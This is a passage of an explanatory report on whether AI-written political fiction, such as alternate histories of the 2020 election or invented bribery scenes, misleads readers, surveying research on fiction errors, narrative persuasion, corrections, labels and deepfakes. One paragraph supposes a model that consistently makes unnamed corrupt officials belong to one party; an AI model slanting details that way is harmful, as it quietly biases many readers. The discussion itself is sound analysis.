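Another of Gerrig's experiments comes closest to a story about an election. In *Suspense in the absence of uncertainty* (1989), people read short accounts of famous events, such as George Washington becoming the first US president. Some versions made the outcome seem doubtful by introducing an obstacle, and others made it seem likely. Readers of the doubtful version did worse at confirming that Washington had become president, and in two further experiments such readers were still slower after a brief delay. The effect disappeared when the account resolved the suspense.

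The Conversation concludes that the doubtful version made readers "significantly less sure of what they already knew". That may be too strong, since people can take longer to answer a question without having changed their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* discusses a similar puzzle, in which film fans say they still feel suspense when they rewatch a favourite action film, even though they remember the ending. Gerrig's readers may likewise have been able to recall the answer while the story held their attention on what could go wrong.

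Still, the experiment shows that a story can affect how readers respond to even a very familiar election result. A tense chapter about the 2020 count might make someone a little slower to say who won. But Gerrig's results don't suggest that readers came away believing John Adams was the first president, and beliefs about the 2020 election should be harder to change because most adult Americans remember it. Unlike Gerrig's accounts, an alternate history eventually resolves the suspense by telling the reader that the wrong candidate won, which could matter.

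### Which claims in a political story the evidence covers

The Conversation introduces its discussion of these experiments with a story in which a character mentions that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, and suggests that readers' knowledge of the real result may be less safe than they think. The experiments give little support for applying this to an alternate history. In most of them, the false claim was a remark that readers could pass over without noticing the error. Readers of an alternate history can hardly miss the false outcome, and Rapp's participants were protected when they had a pencil because they recognised false claims as they read.

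Readers are also less likely to believe claims that are wildly wrong. Rapp found that readers may accept St Petersburg as the capital of Russia but are much harder to persuade that it is Brasilia, which they don't associate with Russia. To most Americans, the claim that Trump won in 2020 is obviously false, but it is less absurd than the Brasilia claim because he was one of the two main candidates.

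Participants in *Creating illusions of knowledge* were highly confident of the right answers and still repeated the errors. This is a fair argument for caution, since a fact isn't safe just because it is well known. But a person can be certain which ocean is the largest without having thought about it since school, whereas news reports and conversations have repeated the president's name almost every day. The case for caution is stronger for readers who already believe that Trump won in 2020. They won't see an error to reject, and a story could make the claim more familiar still, though it is hard to know how much one more repetition adds after several years of hearing it.

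The evidence applies much better to dates, rules and procedures. In a thriller where Trump wins, for example, an election lawyer might remark that a governor may throw out a county's ballots if he suspects fraud. The remark sounds like background a novelist would have researched, and few people know enough election law to question it. It closely resembles the errors in the 2003 experiments. *Inferring facts from fiction* (Butler, Dennis and Marsh, 2012) found that errors in stories also affect readers' memory of related information. Someone who accepts the lawyer's remark might therefore infer that governors have used this power before.

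People may rely on fiction most for places and events they have never seen. In May 2026 Marsh's group published a study, listed in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, on how people use memories of fiction to imagine things they have not experienced. Few voters have spent a night in a counting centre, so much of their picture of one may come from films or stories.

Invented causes are a harder case. "The Kidnapping" contained general claims about what causes or prevents harm, and readers absorbed some of them. The story in which Stacey Abrams loses the governorship because of voter suppression contains a similar claim. But the experiments mostly avoided subjects on which people have political loyalties. A Republican might examine the Abrams story more closely than anyone examined the remark about seat belts, and a Democrat might examine it less closely. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing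 Things That Are Not True*, warn that political misconceptions, such as the belief that Barack Obama was not born in the United States, come from a combination of mental processes and that "there is not one simple trick" to creating them. A single story is therefore unlikely to convince someone that an election was stolen, though it could supply a detail that the person later repeats as a reason for thinking so.

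The experiments are least helpful for scenes of invented misconduct, such as a living politician taking a bribe. Researchers who used "The Kidnapping" asked readers about teeth, seat belts and mental illness. They had no need to ask whether Brad had really been kidnapped, because he is a fictional character. When the character is a real senator, an event in the plot is also a claim about the world. Readers may treat that event as fiction, as they do Brad's kidnapping, or believe it, as they do a remark about health. The studies cannot show which happens, and it probably depends on what readers already think of the senator.

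Chatbot users also differ from the participants in an experiment, who were not told which claims were false. A user who asks for a story in which fraud decides an election has chosen that premise, so the model is unlikely to mislead them about it. But the model supplies every detail the user did not specify, including the name of the law, the number of ballots and the hour at which the observers went home, and the user cannot tell which of these are real without looking them up. Anyone who reads a copy of the story has the same difficulty, and did not choose the premise either.

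A model can avoid many of these errors without refusing the story. It can let Trump win in 2020 and still give Georgia its 16 electoral votes, and it can describe the real recount procedure before a character breaks it. When the plot needs a false procedure or a secret crime, accurate background details may make the invention more believable. Rapp's research suggests that a fantasy setting could help in such cases, since readers took fewer errors from fantasy stories than from realistic ones. However, most of these users don't want a fantasy story.

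## Whether stories change opinions about real events

A story can change readers' opinions without changing what they believe happened. Someone who reads a thriller in which the 2020 election is stolen may still believe that Biden won, but trust vote counters a little less. Asking only whether readers believed the plot would miss that change.

Researchers measure several things that people often group together as "influence". A belief is about what is true, such as who won an election. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view, for example of voting by post. Suspicion is a general readiness to think that officials conspire, even if the person can't name a case. People also have a sense of what was likely, including how close the loser came to winning.

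A story can change readers' attitudes without misleading them. Novelists have long tried to make readers angry about real injustices, and a lab that objected to this would be objecting to political fiction in general. Labs have better reason to worry about stories that leave readers with false beliefs or with suspicions based on invented events.

### How absorption might persuade

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) sets out the best-known theory of how stories persuade. It describes transportation as a state in which a reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings concentrate on the events of a story. An absorbed reader is less inclined to argue with the text. The events may also feel somewhat like personal experience, and the reader may grow attached to characters and give their views more weight. An editorial, by contrast, presents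 arguments for readers to weigh.

Green and Brock measured transportation, or absorption in a story, with a questionnaire of fifteen statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", which readers rated on a seven-point scale. They tried it with "Murder at the Mall", a true account in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The account contains no argument that psychiatric patients need closer supervision or that shopping centres are dangerous. But in an experiment with 97 students, the more absorbed half favoured tighter restrictions on patients, scoring 96 out of 120 against 87 for the less absorbed half, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The more absorbed half also thought stabbings were more common.

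In a second experiment, students went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false. The less absorbed half drew between ten and eleven circles on average, compared with about four for the more absorbed half. Green and Brock also told some readers that the text was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story. Both groups were equally absorbed and mostly held similar opinions afterwards. A novelist isn't lying when she presents a story as fiction, but the label did little to stop these readers from drawing conclusions about the real world.

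Most of these results compare absorbed readers with less absorbed readers of the same text, so they can't show how much the story changed anyone's opinions. People who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with another 50 students and found that opinions recorded weeks earlier did not predict absorption. In their fourth experiment, they gave some readers instructions that reduced absorption, and agreement with the story fell too, which is better evidence that absorption is a cause.

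### How large the effects are

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found an average correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it, across 37 studies with 7,376 people. This means that exposure accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in what people believed. For attitudes, the correlation was 0.19. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies and found a much smaller correlation of 0.063.

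*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest analysis. It covers randomised experiments on films, television and radio, including 63 comparisons between people given a story and people given nothing or something unrelated. The average effect was 0.236 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's answers vary. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, the story would move the average answer by 0.4 of a point.

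The table puts these results on a common scale. Each number shows where a typical person who saw the story would rank among 100 people who never saw it, ordered from least to most agreement with its message. If the story had no effect, the rank would be about 50.

| Experiments | Average effect | Position among 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard, beliefs | r = 0.17 | 63rd |
| Braddock and Dillard, attitudes | r = 0.19 | 65th |
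| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | r = 0.063 | 55th |
| Rahmani and colleagues, all settings | 0.236 standard deviations | 59th |
| Rahmani and colleagues, laboratory only | 0.322 standard deviations | 63rd |
| Rahmani and colleagues, field only | 0.112 standard deviations | 54th |

Field experiments, in which people encounter a programme in something like ordinary life, are the best guide to effects outside the laboratory. Their average effect was about a third of that in laboratory experiments, and the margin of error includes zero. A chatbot's story is text, which Rahmani and colleagues excluded, and the health analysis found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Most of the pooled experiments dealt with health or prejudice, and people may be easier to persuade on those subjects than on who won an election.

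Stories may not persuade better than plain statements of the same message. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 direct comparisons. On average the stories were more persuasive by 0.231 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from 0.133 less persuasive to 0.595 more persuasive. Anyone who wants a model to refuse a political story because it could persuade readers should therefore explain why the model may write an opinion article on the same subject.

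The average effect was 0.199 in experiments that measured opinions after a delay and 0.268 in those that measured them immediately after exposure, which was not a significant difference. Because the two figures come from different experiments, they are weak evidence that the effect lasts. In studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects, the effect almost always shrank. The growth that Appel and Richter reported over two weeks therefore seems to be unusual.

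### Films about conspiracies and politicians

Oliver Stone's film *JFK* (1991) dramatises President Kennedy's assassination in 1963 and attributes it to a conspiracy. Lisa Butler, Cheryl Koopman and Philip Zimbardo questioned viewers before and after they saw the film, for a study published in 1995. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Liberals and the Movies*, the film doubled viewers' anger and made them less likely to say they would vote or give money to a campaign, which the researchers put down to a feeling of helplessness. Viewers' beliefs about specific political issues also changed.

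These people had chosen to see a film about a conspiracy, and the intentions they reported soon after it are weak evidence of what they would do on polling day. Robins, a political scientist at Tulane University, argued that such films mostly harden and exaggerate what people already think. Even so, *JFK* had an effect that a test of factual knowledge would have missed, since a viewer could leave with no new belief about who fired the shots and still see less point in voting.

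*The Implications of Fictional Media for Political Beliefs* (Mulligan and Habel, 2013) reports a controlled experiment with *Wag the Dog*, a comedy in which a president's aides fake a war to distract the public from a scandal. People who watched it were more likely than those who didn't to believe that the US government had fabricated a war for political gain and would do so again. The president in the film is fictional, so viewers had not mistaken the plot for history.

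Other conspiracy stories have had no such effect. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed Belgians an episode of *The X-Files* involving secret contact with aliens, murdered witnesses and an elite that plans to rule the world. Half the participants answered questions about conspiracies before watching and half afterwards. The first study, with 78 people, found no effect but was too small to rule out a modest one. A second, with 166, also found none, and the combined results were strong evidence that the episode did not increase belief in conspiracies.

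In 2026 *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* also reported that people who had just watched a film were no more conspiratorial than people about to watch it. It suggests that *JFK* may have had an effect when these stories did not because it seemed more plausible or had more basis in fact. Plausibility fits the results better, because *Wag the Dog* is not based on a real case of a faked war. Most people find it easier to believe that a president's advisers would lie about a war than that they are hiding aliens. A story in which a county official alters a vote total is closer to *Wag the Dog* in plausibility.

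In *Our House of Cards?*, Morris and Evans (2014) tested how long such changes last. They recruited 87 American students and showed some of them the first episode of *House of Cards*, a drama about a ruthless congressman. A control group watched the comedy *The Office*. The students rated how strongly they agreed that effective politicians must be ruthless, on a seven-point scale. The control group averaged 2.90. Those who answered straight after *House of Cards* averaged 4.59, and a separate group who answered two weeks after watching it averaged 3.90.

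Morris and Evans concluded that the effect on views of politicians had faded, because the later group did not differ significantly from the control group. But the later group still scored a full point higher, and with only about 30 people in that group and 21 in the control group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The episode did not significantly affect whether students intended to vote. Two weeks later, its viewers were more likely to find politics too complicated to understand, but a government shutdown had begun in the meantime and may have been partly responsible.

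Political films can increase people's trust in government as well as their cynicism about it. Pautz (2015), in *Films can have a major influence on how people view government*, found that many people trusted the government more after watching *Argo* or *Zero Dark Thirty*, both of which show American intelligence officers succeeding. An AI lab that discouraged stories about corrupt officials but allowed stories about heroic ones would favour one kind of influence over another.

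Stories may also have less influence on opinions about familiar disputes. Nera and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Slater and others in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty and removed the link between that support and how liberal or conservative viewers were. A drama sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for it, and the researchers suggested that Americans were already arguing about it too much for one film to make a difference. The 2020 election has also been debated heavily, so a story about it probably has less effect than one about an issue on which readers have no settled view.

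### Imagining a different winner

In the studies above, people watched or read a finished story. Readers of an alternate history also imagine an outcome that did not occur, and psychologists have studied that kind of imagining separately.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students shortly before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than did students who imagined Ford winning. Carroll explained this by the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A student who has just pictured Carter giving a victory speech can easily picture it again, and may take that ease as a sign that it will happen.

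Carroll found a similar effect in a second experiment, on predictions about a college football team. In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested then thought that event more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. These experiments support the general principle, but none of them repeated the election study. Carroll mainly compared students who had imagined opposite results, so the gap between them may be wider than the effect of imagining one result alone.

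Carroll measured expectations about an election that had not yet happened. The finding applies poorly to most alternate history, because readers already know how the real events turned out. A vivid story in which Trump wins in 2020 might, at most, make readers feel that he came closer than he did. The finding applies much better to stories about a coming vote. Someone who reads in October that a candidate wins in November may become more confident of it, and supporters who were sure of victory may find a real defeat harder to accept, though Carroll did not test whether they do.

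In *It Could Have Been True* (2018), the psychologist Daniel Effron asked participants how unethical it was to tell political claims that they knew were false, such as the claim that Trump's inauguration in 2017 drew a record crowd. Those who first thought about how a claim could have been true, for instance if the weather had been better, judged it less unethical to tell when it suited their own politics. If it suited the other side, the effect was smaller and less reliable, partly because people found the imagined alternative less plausible.

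Effron found this pattern in three studies with 2,783 people. In 2022 he and Beth Anne Helgason reported six further studies in which people were more lenient towards a falsehood after imagining how it might come true in future. These six studies are good support for the general idea, though they come from the same research group. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (Effron et al., 2024) argues that people are free to imagine alternatives that suit what they already believe, and that these alternatives influence what they condemn and excuse.

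This may be the most relevant finding for the story that ChatGPT refused to write in 2023. A Trump supporter who reads a detailed account of how Trump might have won can still know that he lost, yet become more forgiving of politicians who lie about the result. A Clinton supporter could react the same way to the Clinton story, so the finding gives a lab no reason to allow one story and refuse the other.

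But Effron's participants considered a brief alternative scenario and then rated a specific lie, whereas readers of a novel may never connect the story to anything a politician has said. An alternate history can also make the lie harder to excuse. If Trump wins in the story only because of a scandal that never happened, the reader may notice how much would have had to change for him to win.

### Persuasion by AI-written text

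Most experiments on persuasion by AI use arguments or conversations rather than fiction. In *Can AI tell good stories?* (2024), Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu compared stories from earlier persuasion research with versions ChatGPT wrote from the same material. Readers found ChatGPT's versions slightly less absorbing but argued with them less. When the researchers named an AI as the author, readers were less absorbed, argued more and agreed less with the story's message.

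Chatbot users know that an AI wrote their story, so some of this resistance may protect them, but someone who comes across a copy may not know. Models also now write much better than they did when Chu and Liu ran their experiments, so the small deficit in absorption may have disappeared.

The largest experiments tested conversations with AI models. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation was roughly 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from a model. The researchers gave the models several strategies, including storytelling, and the most effective was to supply many facts and much evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

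In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had voters talk with AI models before the 2024 US election. A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

These results don't show that a short story would have the same effect. The conversations were meant to persuade, and the models could answer each objection as it came up, which a story can't do. The results are more relevant when a user asks for a scene in which a character proves to a sceptical friend that the 2020 election was stolen. The scene is fictional, but most of its text is an argument, and the model has to invent the evidence. A model could have the friend raise the real objections, which would often make the scene better drama.

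### One private story and a mass audience

Suppose that 30 in every 100 people agree that election officials often cheat. If a story about a crooked official had the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found in field experiments, and if opinions follow a bell curve, about 34 would agree afterwards. The story would therefore have about a one in 25 chance of persuading any given reader. A broadcaster that showed the same story to a million people might persuade 40,000 of them.

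The true figure for a chatbot's story could be lower, or zero, because the field estimate is uncertain and comes from film, television and radio. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract people who would avoid an open argument. A story loses that advantage when its only reader is the user who requested it, who has usually chosen the premise and in many cases will already agree with it. The story can regain the advantage if the user publishes it.

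The effects of millions of private stories on opinion may largely cancel out, because users ask for different things. One user wants a story in which Trump wins in 2020, another wants one in which Clinton wins in 2016, and a third wants one about a robbery at a counting centre. The effects would not cancel out if the model consistently filled in a detail the same way. For example, if it made the corrupt official a Republican whenever the user left the party unspecified, readers of many different stories would all see that detail. No single user could detect this pattern, but the lab could find it by comparing large numbers of stories.

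The effect of repeated exposure is harder to assess because most of the experiments described here tested a single film, episode or text. Someone who asks for a new chapter about the stolen election every evening for three months gets far more of one message than the students who watched an hour of *House of Cards*. Repetition tends to make claims more believable, but each chapter might also have less effect as the reader gets used to the premise.

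## Whether notes, labels and corrections help

A lab that worries about these effects can have the model write the story and add a note, instead of refusing or handing the story over without comment. This is a good compromise for some requests. In experiments, notes that name a particular error and give the truth have worked far better than general reminders.

### General reminders

The simplest note is a line such as "This is a work of fiction". In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio gave students a stronger one, warning them that the stories contained errors. The warning did not reduce the number of errors the students later repeated. According to Rapp and colleagues, this was true whether the warning came before or after the story.

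Marsh and Fazio ran a second experiment to test whether readers had no attention to spare for checking. They warned everyone and wrote the stories at two levels of difficulty, one suitable for eleven-year-olds and the other for seventeen-year-olds. The easier stories did not help people avoid the errors. Only checking for errors sentence by sentence did, and few people would read a thriller that way for pleasure. Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, reports that even with this checking, about 5 per cent of the errors readers had noticed still turned up in their answers.

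Pointing out doubtful passages can make readers more likely to repeat the errors in them. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, printed some phrases in red and had readers decide whether each was correct. Readers were more likely to repeat an error if it was in red, even when it contradicted a well-known fact. A note warning that "the details about Georgia's ballot rules may be inaccurate" could have a similar effect, since it draws attention to the rules without giving the right ones.

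General reminders probably fail because readers who know that a story is fiction still don't know which parts of it are true. The label doesn't make people less absorbed in the story either. *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* reports that viewers were equally absorbed in a filmed interview whether or not they thought it was fictional. Those who thought it was fictional were more willing to sympathise with the immoral man in it, though they did not necessarily approve of what he had done.

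A general reminder is more useful to someone who doesn't know that the text is a story. RTBF's viewers needed to be told during the first half-hour of the bulletin about Flemish independence that it was fiction. The experiments on story errors did not test this use, because their participants already knew they were reading stories.

### Notes that give the truth

The best evidence for specific notes comes from research on history films. In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009) had students read accurate texts and watch film clips on the same subjects. The clips agreed with the texts on some points and contradicted them on others. Before each clip, students received a specific warning about the clip's error, a general warning or no warning. A week later they answered questions about the texts.

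Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn* lists errors of this kind. In *Tombstone*, for example, Doc Holliday shoots Johnny Ringo dead, but Holliday was in a Colorado courtroom that day, and Ringo's death was officially ruled a suicide. When a clip contradicted the text, students gave the film's version as much as half the time. A general warning did not prevent this, but a specific one worked. Education Week (2009) gives an example of the wording: "the film presented it this way but it really happened like this".

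Andrew Butler said that the specific warning "completely negated" the effect of the error, though the paper describes a substantial reduction. The study tested only 54 students, and they had also read the correct facts in a text, which chatbot users usually haven't. Butler told Live Science that over a longer period people might forget the warning but remember the error (*Students Recall More Hollywood than History*).

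Teachers sometimes ask pupils to find the mistakes in a film. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) tested this exercise in *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* and found that it did not stop people from learning the errors. Some people spotted a mistake and later repeated it. Telling people what the film had got wrong reduced the problem substantially. These results apply directly to dramatisations.

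### Why a correction may not be enough

False information can keep affecting a person's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The classic demonstration is an experiment by Johnson and Seifert. Connor Desai and Reimers repeated it online in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (2018).

Participants read fifteen short messages about a warehouse fire. The sixth message implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders helped cause it. In the thirteenth, some participants learn that the warehouse held no such materials. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions. People often keep blaming the gas cylinders, even when they remember the correction.

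One explanation is that people build a mental model of how an event happened, and when a correction removes the cause, they fill the gap with the cause they have just learned is false. Johnson and Seifert's design therefore gives another group evidence of a replacement cause, arson. This usually reduces references to the gas cylinders considerably. Connor Desai and Reimers found that corrections helped with or without a replacement cause, but with only 78 participants they could not tell whether the replacement added anything.

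Readers of a novel know from the start that it is invented, but people have reason to believe a news report until it is corrected. The warehouse experiment is therefore a better guide to a fake bulletin shared as news than to a novel. Correcting either one can still leave a gap in the reader's explanation of events. With only the note "nobody forged ballots in Georgia", a suspicious reader has no other explanation for Trump's loss there. A better note would add that Biden received about 12,000 more votes and that a hand count of the ballots confirmed his win.

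### Wording and timing

A note may work better if it repeats the false claim, even though repetition makes claims feel familiar. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, corrections worked better when they reminded people of the original claim. The reminder seems to help readers notice the conflict and replace the old information. Eslick's red phrases also drew attention to errors, but they did not give the correct information.

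*You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) cites earlier research showing that corrections work better when they are detailed and come from a credible source. The study tested whether presenting a correction as a story also helps. In one example, people first read that arson had caused a wildfire. The plain correction said that an investigation had traced the fire to a fallen power pole, while the narrative version followed a fire chief who inspected the scene and noticed that the pole's wood had rotted.

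Across three experiments with 2,279 people, the narrative corrections worked no better than the plain ones. In the wildfire experiment, people who read either kind of correction relied on the false cause almost as little as people whose report had never mentioned it, although the benefit was smaller after two days. Two plain sentences from a model should therefore work as well as an invented historian who corrects the error in an epilogue.

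A label's timing affects how well it works. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false headlines tagged "true" or "false", then tested them a week later without the tags. Tags shown just after a headline reduced mistakes by 25.3 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown beforehand increased mistakes by 6.6 per cent in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7 per cent in the other. Brashier and colleagues think a tag after the headline works like feedback on a judgement the reader has already made.

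Butler's warnings came before the film and still worked, perhaps because they included the correct fact and not just a tag. For most stories, a note is better at the end, where it doesn't give away the plot. But a fake bulletin needs its note at the start, because some people will read only the headline. Neither position guarantees a lasting effect on political beliefs. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* compared warnings before, during and after false news items and found that they helped only briefly before partisan bias returned.

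### Labels that say AI made it

Some labels identify who wrote a text without indicating whether it is true. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't name an author to the rest. On average, the messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 92 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds.

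The researchers had corrected factual errors in these messages and chosen issues that few people had strong views about. People may react differently to fiction, because the readers in Chu and Liu's experiment agreed less with a story when they thought an AI had written it.

Labels on misleading images have had a modest effect. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several labels with 7,579 Americans, using AI-made images that fact-checkers or journalists had already flagged. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

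An AI label can also make people doubt things that are true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found this even for headlines humans had written, because readers assumed an AI had produced the whole article. On a story about the 2020 election, such a label would make readers doubt the real electoral vote count as much as the invented forgery.

### Viewers who knew the video was fake

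The strongest evidence against relying on disclaimers comes from experiments with deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of people doing or saying things they never did. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a one-minute deepfake in which a local official, John Carter, appears to admit taking a bribe. They also filmed a genuine version with an actor. Before watching, some people read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video had been flagged as one. The table gives the share of viewers in the second experiment who judged Carter guilty because of the video.

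| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

When noise drowned out the confession, the figure was 10.4 per cent. The specific warning helped a good deal, but nearly half the viewers still relied on the fake video. Disbelief in the warning can't fully explain this, because in the first experiment 53.8 per cent of the warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

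Carter, however, is a fictional character. Viewers may have judged him guilty in the same way they would judge a murderer in a film guilty, even though they know the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although nothing in the viewers' written explanations suggested it.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. In a video, a fake witness accused an invented politician of a hit-and-run. Viewers who had read that the video was probably fake still thought him guiltier than people who never saw it. When viewers were also told that the witness was a convicted fraudster, about half of the video's effect remained. Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers kept relying on the accusation because they had no other driver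 to blame.

A written scene in which a living senator takes a bribe is probably less convincing than a video, and readers have no real crime to blame on someone. These experiments may therefore overstate the harm that a clearly labelled story would do to the senator, but they still give good reason to doubt that a disclaimer makes an invented crime harmless.

### Signals inside the story

An alternate history can make its fictional frame clear without a note. *What if Hitler had won WWII and met Kennedy in 1964?* tracked eye movements and found that readers compared the story with real history at the first sign of a changed fact, such as Hitler being alive in 1964. After that, they seemed to settle into the invented world and no longer compared it with real history constantly.

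A model can use this by putting the changed outcome in the title or the opening lines. Most American adults would recognise a story that begins "On the morning of his second inauguration, in January 2021, Trump woke early" as alternate history, and the signal remains if someone copies the opening elsewhere. But readers who have settled into the story may not check later details, so the signal does little to keep them from believing an invented election law in chapter three. Dramatisations lack this signal because they don't change the outcome.

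### What notes cost

People can easily remove a note, as they did with the AI label on the video of Meloni's invented speech. A note at the end of a chatbot's reply is even easier to remove, because the user can copy only the text above it. Such a note will therefore do least to stop users who want to deceive people.

A note can also make whatever it doesn't mention seem more reliable. In studies of headlines, warnings on some made the unmarked ones seem more accurate, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Similarly, a reader who sees a correction about forged ballots might assume that the story's recount procedure is real. The evidence is mixed, since Spearing and colleagues also cite studies in which warnings lowered trust in both true and false material. Clark and Lewandowsky found that their general warning made people less sure of Carter's guilt even when the video was genuine,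 and they recommend avoiding such warnings.

A mistaken note does more direct damage. The false, specific warning on the genuine video reduced the share of viewers who relied on its confession from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. A model that attached a confident correction to the story about Stacey Abrams could mislead readers in the same way, because the facts are still in dispute.

Notes can also spoil the work. A user who asked for a story in which Trump wins knows that he lost, and may find the reminder condescending. A novelist drafting forty chapters would have to delete the note from each one.

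Finally, a note can look partisan. If a model adds a reminder that Biden won in 2020 to one story, but adds no note to another in which Clinton wins in 2016, it treats Republican fantasies as dangerous and Democratic ones as harmless. A lab could answer that far more people still dispute the 2020 result. That is a fair reason to be more careful about claims of fraud, but a weak reason to add a note to a story that only changes the winner.

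### The European disclosure rule

European law is designed to limit the damage that labels do to creative work. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfake images, audio or video to disclose that they did so. A legal article on Mondaq explains that the duty is lighter for an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The maker must still disclose the AI-generated material, but in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of the work. A film could presumably do this in its credits.

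Whether the lighter duty applies depends largely on the word "evidently". According to another commentary on Mondaq, written before the final guidelines, any ambiguity would rule it out. A deepfake version of RTBF's bulletin would probably fail that test, because the broadcast depended on viewers not realising it was fiction. The European Commission's final guidelines (2026) have a separate subsection on artistic and fictional deepfakes.

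Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), after an amending law postponed only certain obligations. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* explains that companies with generative AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to those systems' output. Ordinary readers can't see these marks, though software can detect them.

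The deepfake rule doesn't cover written stories. The Act separately requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A short story in a chat window is not published for that purpose. Someone who posts an AI-written election bulletin as news would find it harder to argue that this disclosure requirement doesn't apply.

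### Which requests a note helps

A novel in which Clinton wins in 2016 or Trump wins in 2020 needs no note about the real result, because the opening can establish the changed outcome and most readers already know who won. If the plot depends on a legal power invented for governors, the model could add a sentence after the story explaining that governors don't have this power and who really decides.

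A note is most justified for a story in which secret fraud decides the 2020 election, because readers may not realize the fraud is invented and the model can state the facts. The model should put the note after the story and use it to identify the invented fraud and explain how Biden really won. The note may not persuade readers who are sure the election was stolen, but it gives other readers the facts.

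A note on the Abrams story can say which scenes are invented and that people still disagree about how much Georgia's rules affected the result. No experiment described here tested such a note. The benefits that Butler and Umanath found came from telling people the correct answer, so a note that can only report a disagreement will probably help less.

In the bribery scene, a note should say that the senator's crime is invented. If the scene reads like a report, the note should come first. The deepfake experiments suggest that the accusation may still influence readers somewhat, even with the note. Replacing the senator with a fully fictional character would protect the real one better, but it would change what the user asked for.

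A story narrated by a participant in the Capitol riot may contain no false facts to correct. A model that added a note would then mostly be telling readers what to think of the narrator, which they can work out for themselves.

If a fictional news bulletin names the winner of an election while votes are still being counted, the model can't add a correction saying who really won. It can only say that the bulletin is fictional and that counting continues. The model should say this in both the headline and the body, so that removing it requires rewriting the text. Someone who wants to mislead voters can still do that in a few seconds.

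## What the labs' published rules say

A lab's published rules partly determine whether a model writes a story with a note, writes it without one or declines. A lab's behaviour document and its usage policy can set different rules for the same text. The 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allows models to write a speech supporting a candidate, but OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to use its products for political campaigning.

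Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September. OpenAI's rules apply only to OpenAI's models, so they can't show how Claude or a Microsoft model ought to respond. But the Model Spec includes many sample requests with good and bad replies, so readers can check a particular story request against it in some detail.

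The most important questions for political fiction are whether a fictional frame changes what the model may write, whether real politicians may appear, what the lab prohibits around elections, whether the model must add a note, and whether it must treat both sides alike.

### Editions and levels of authority

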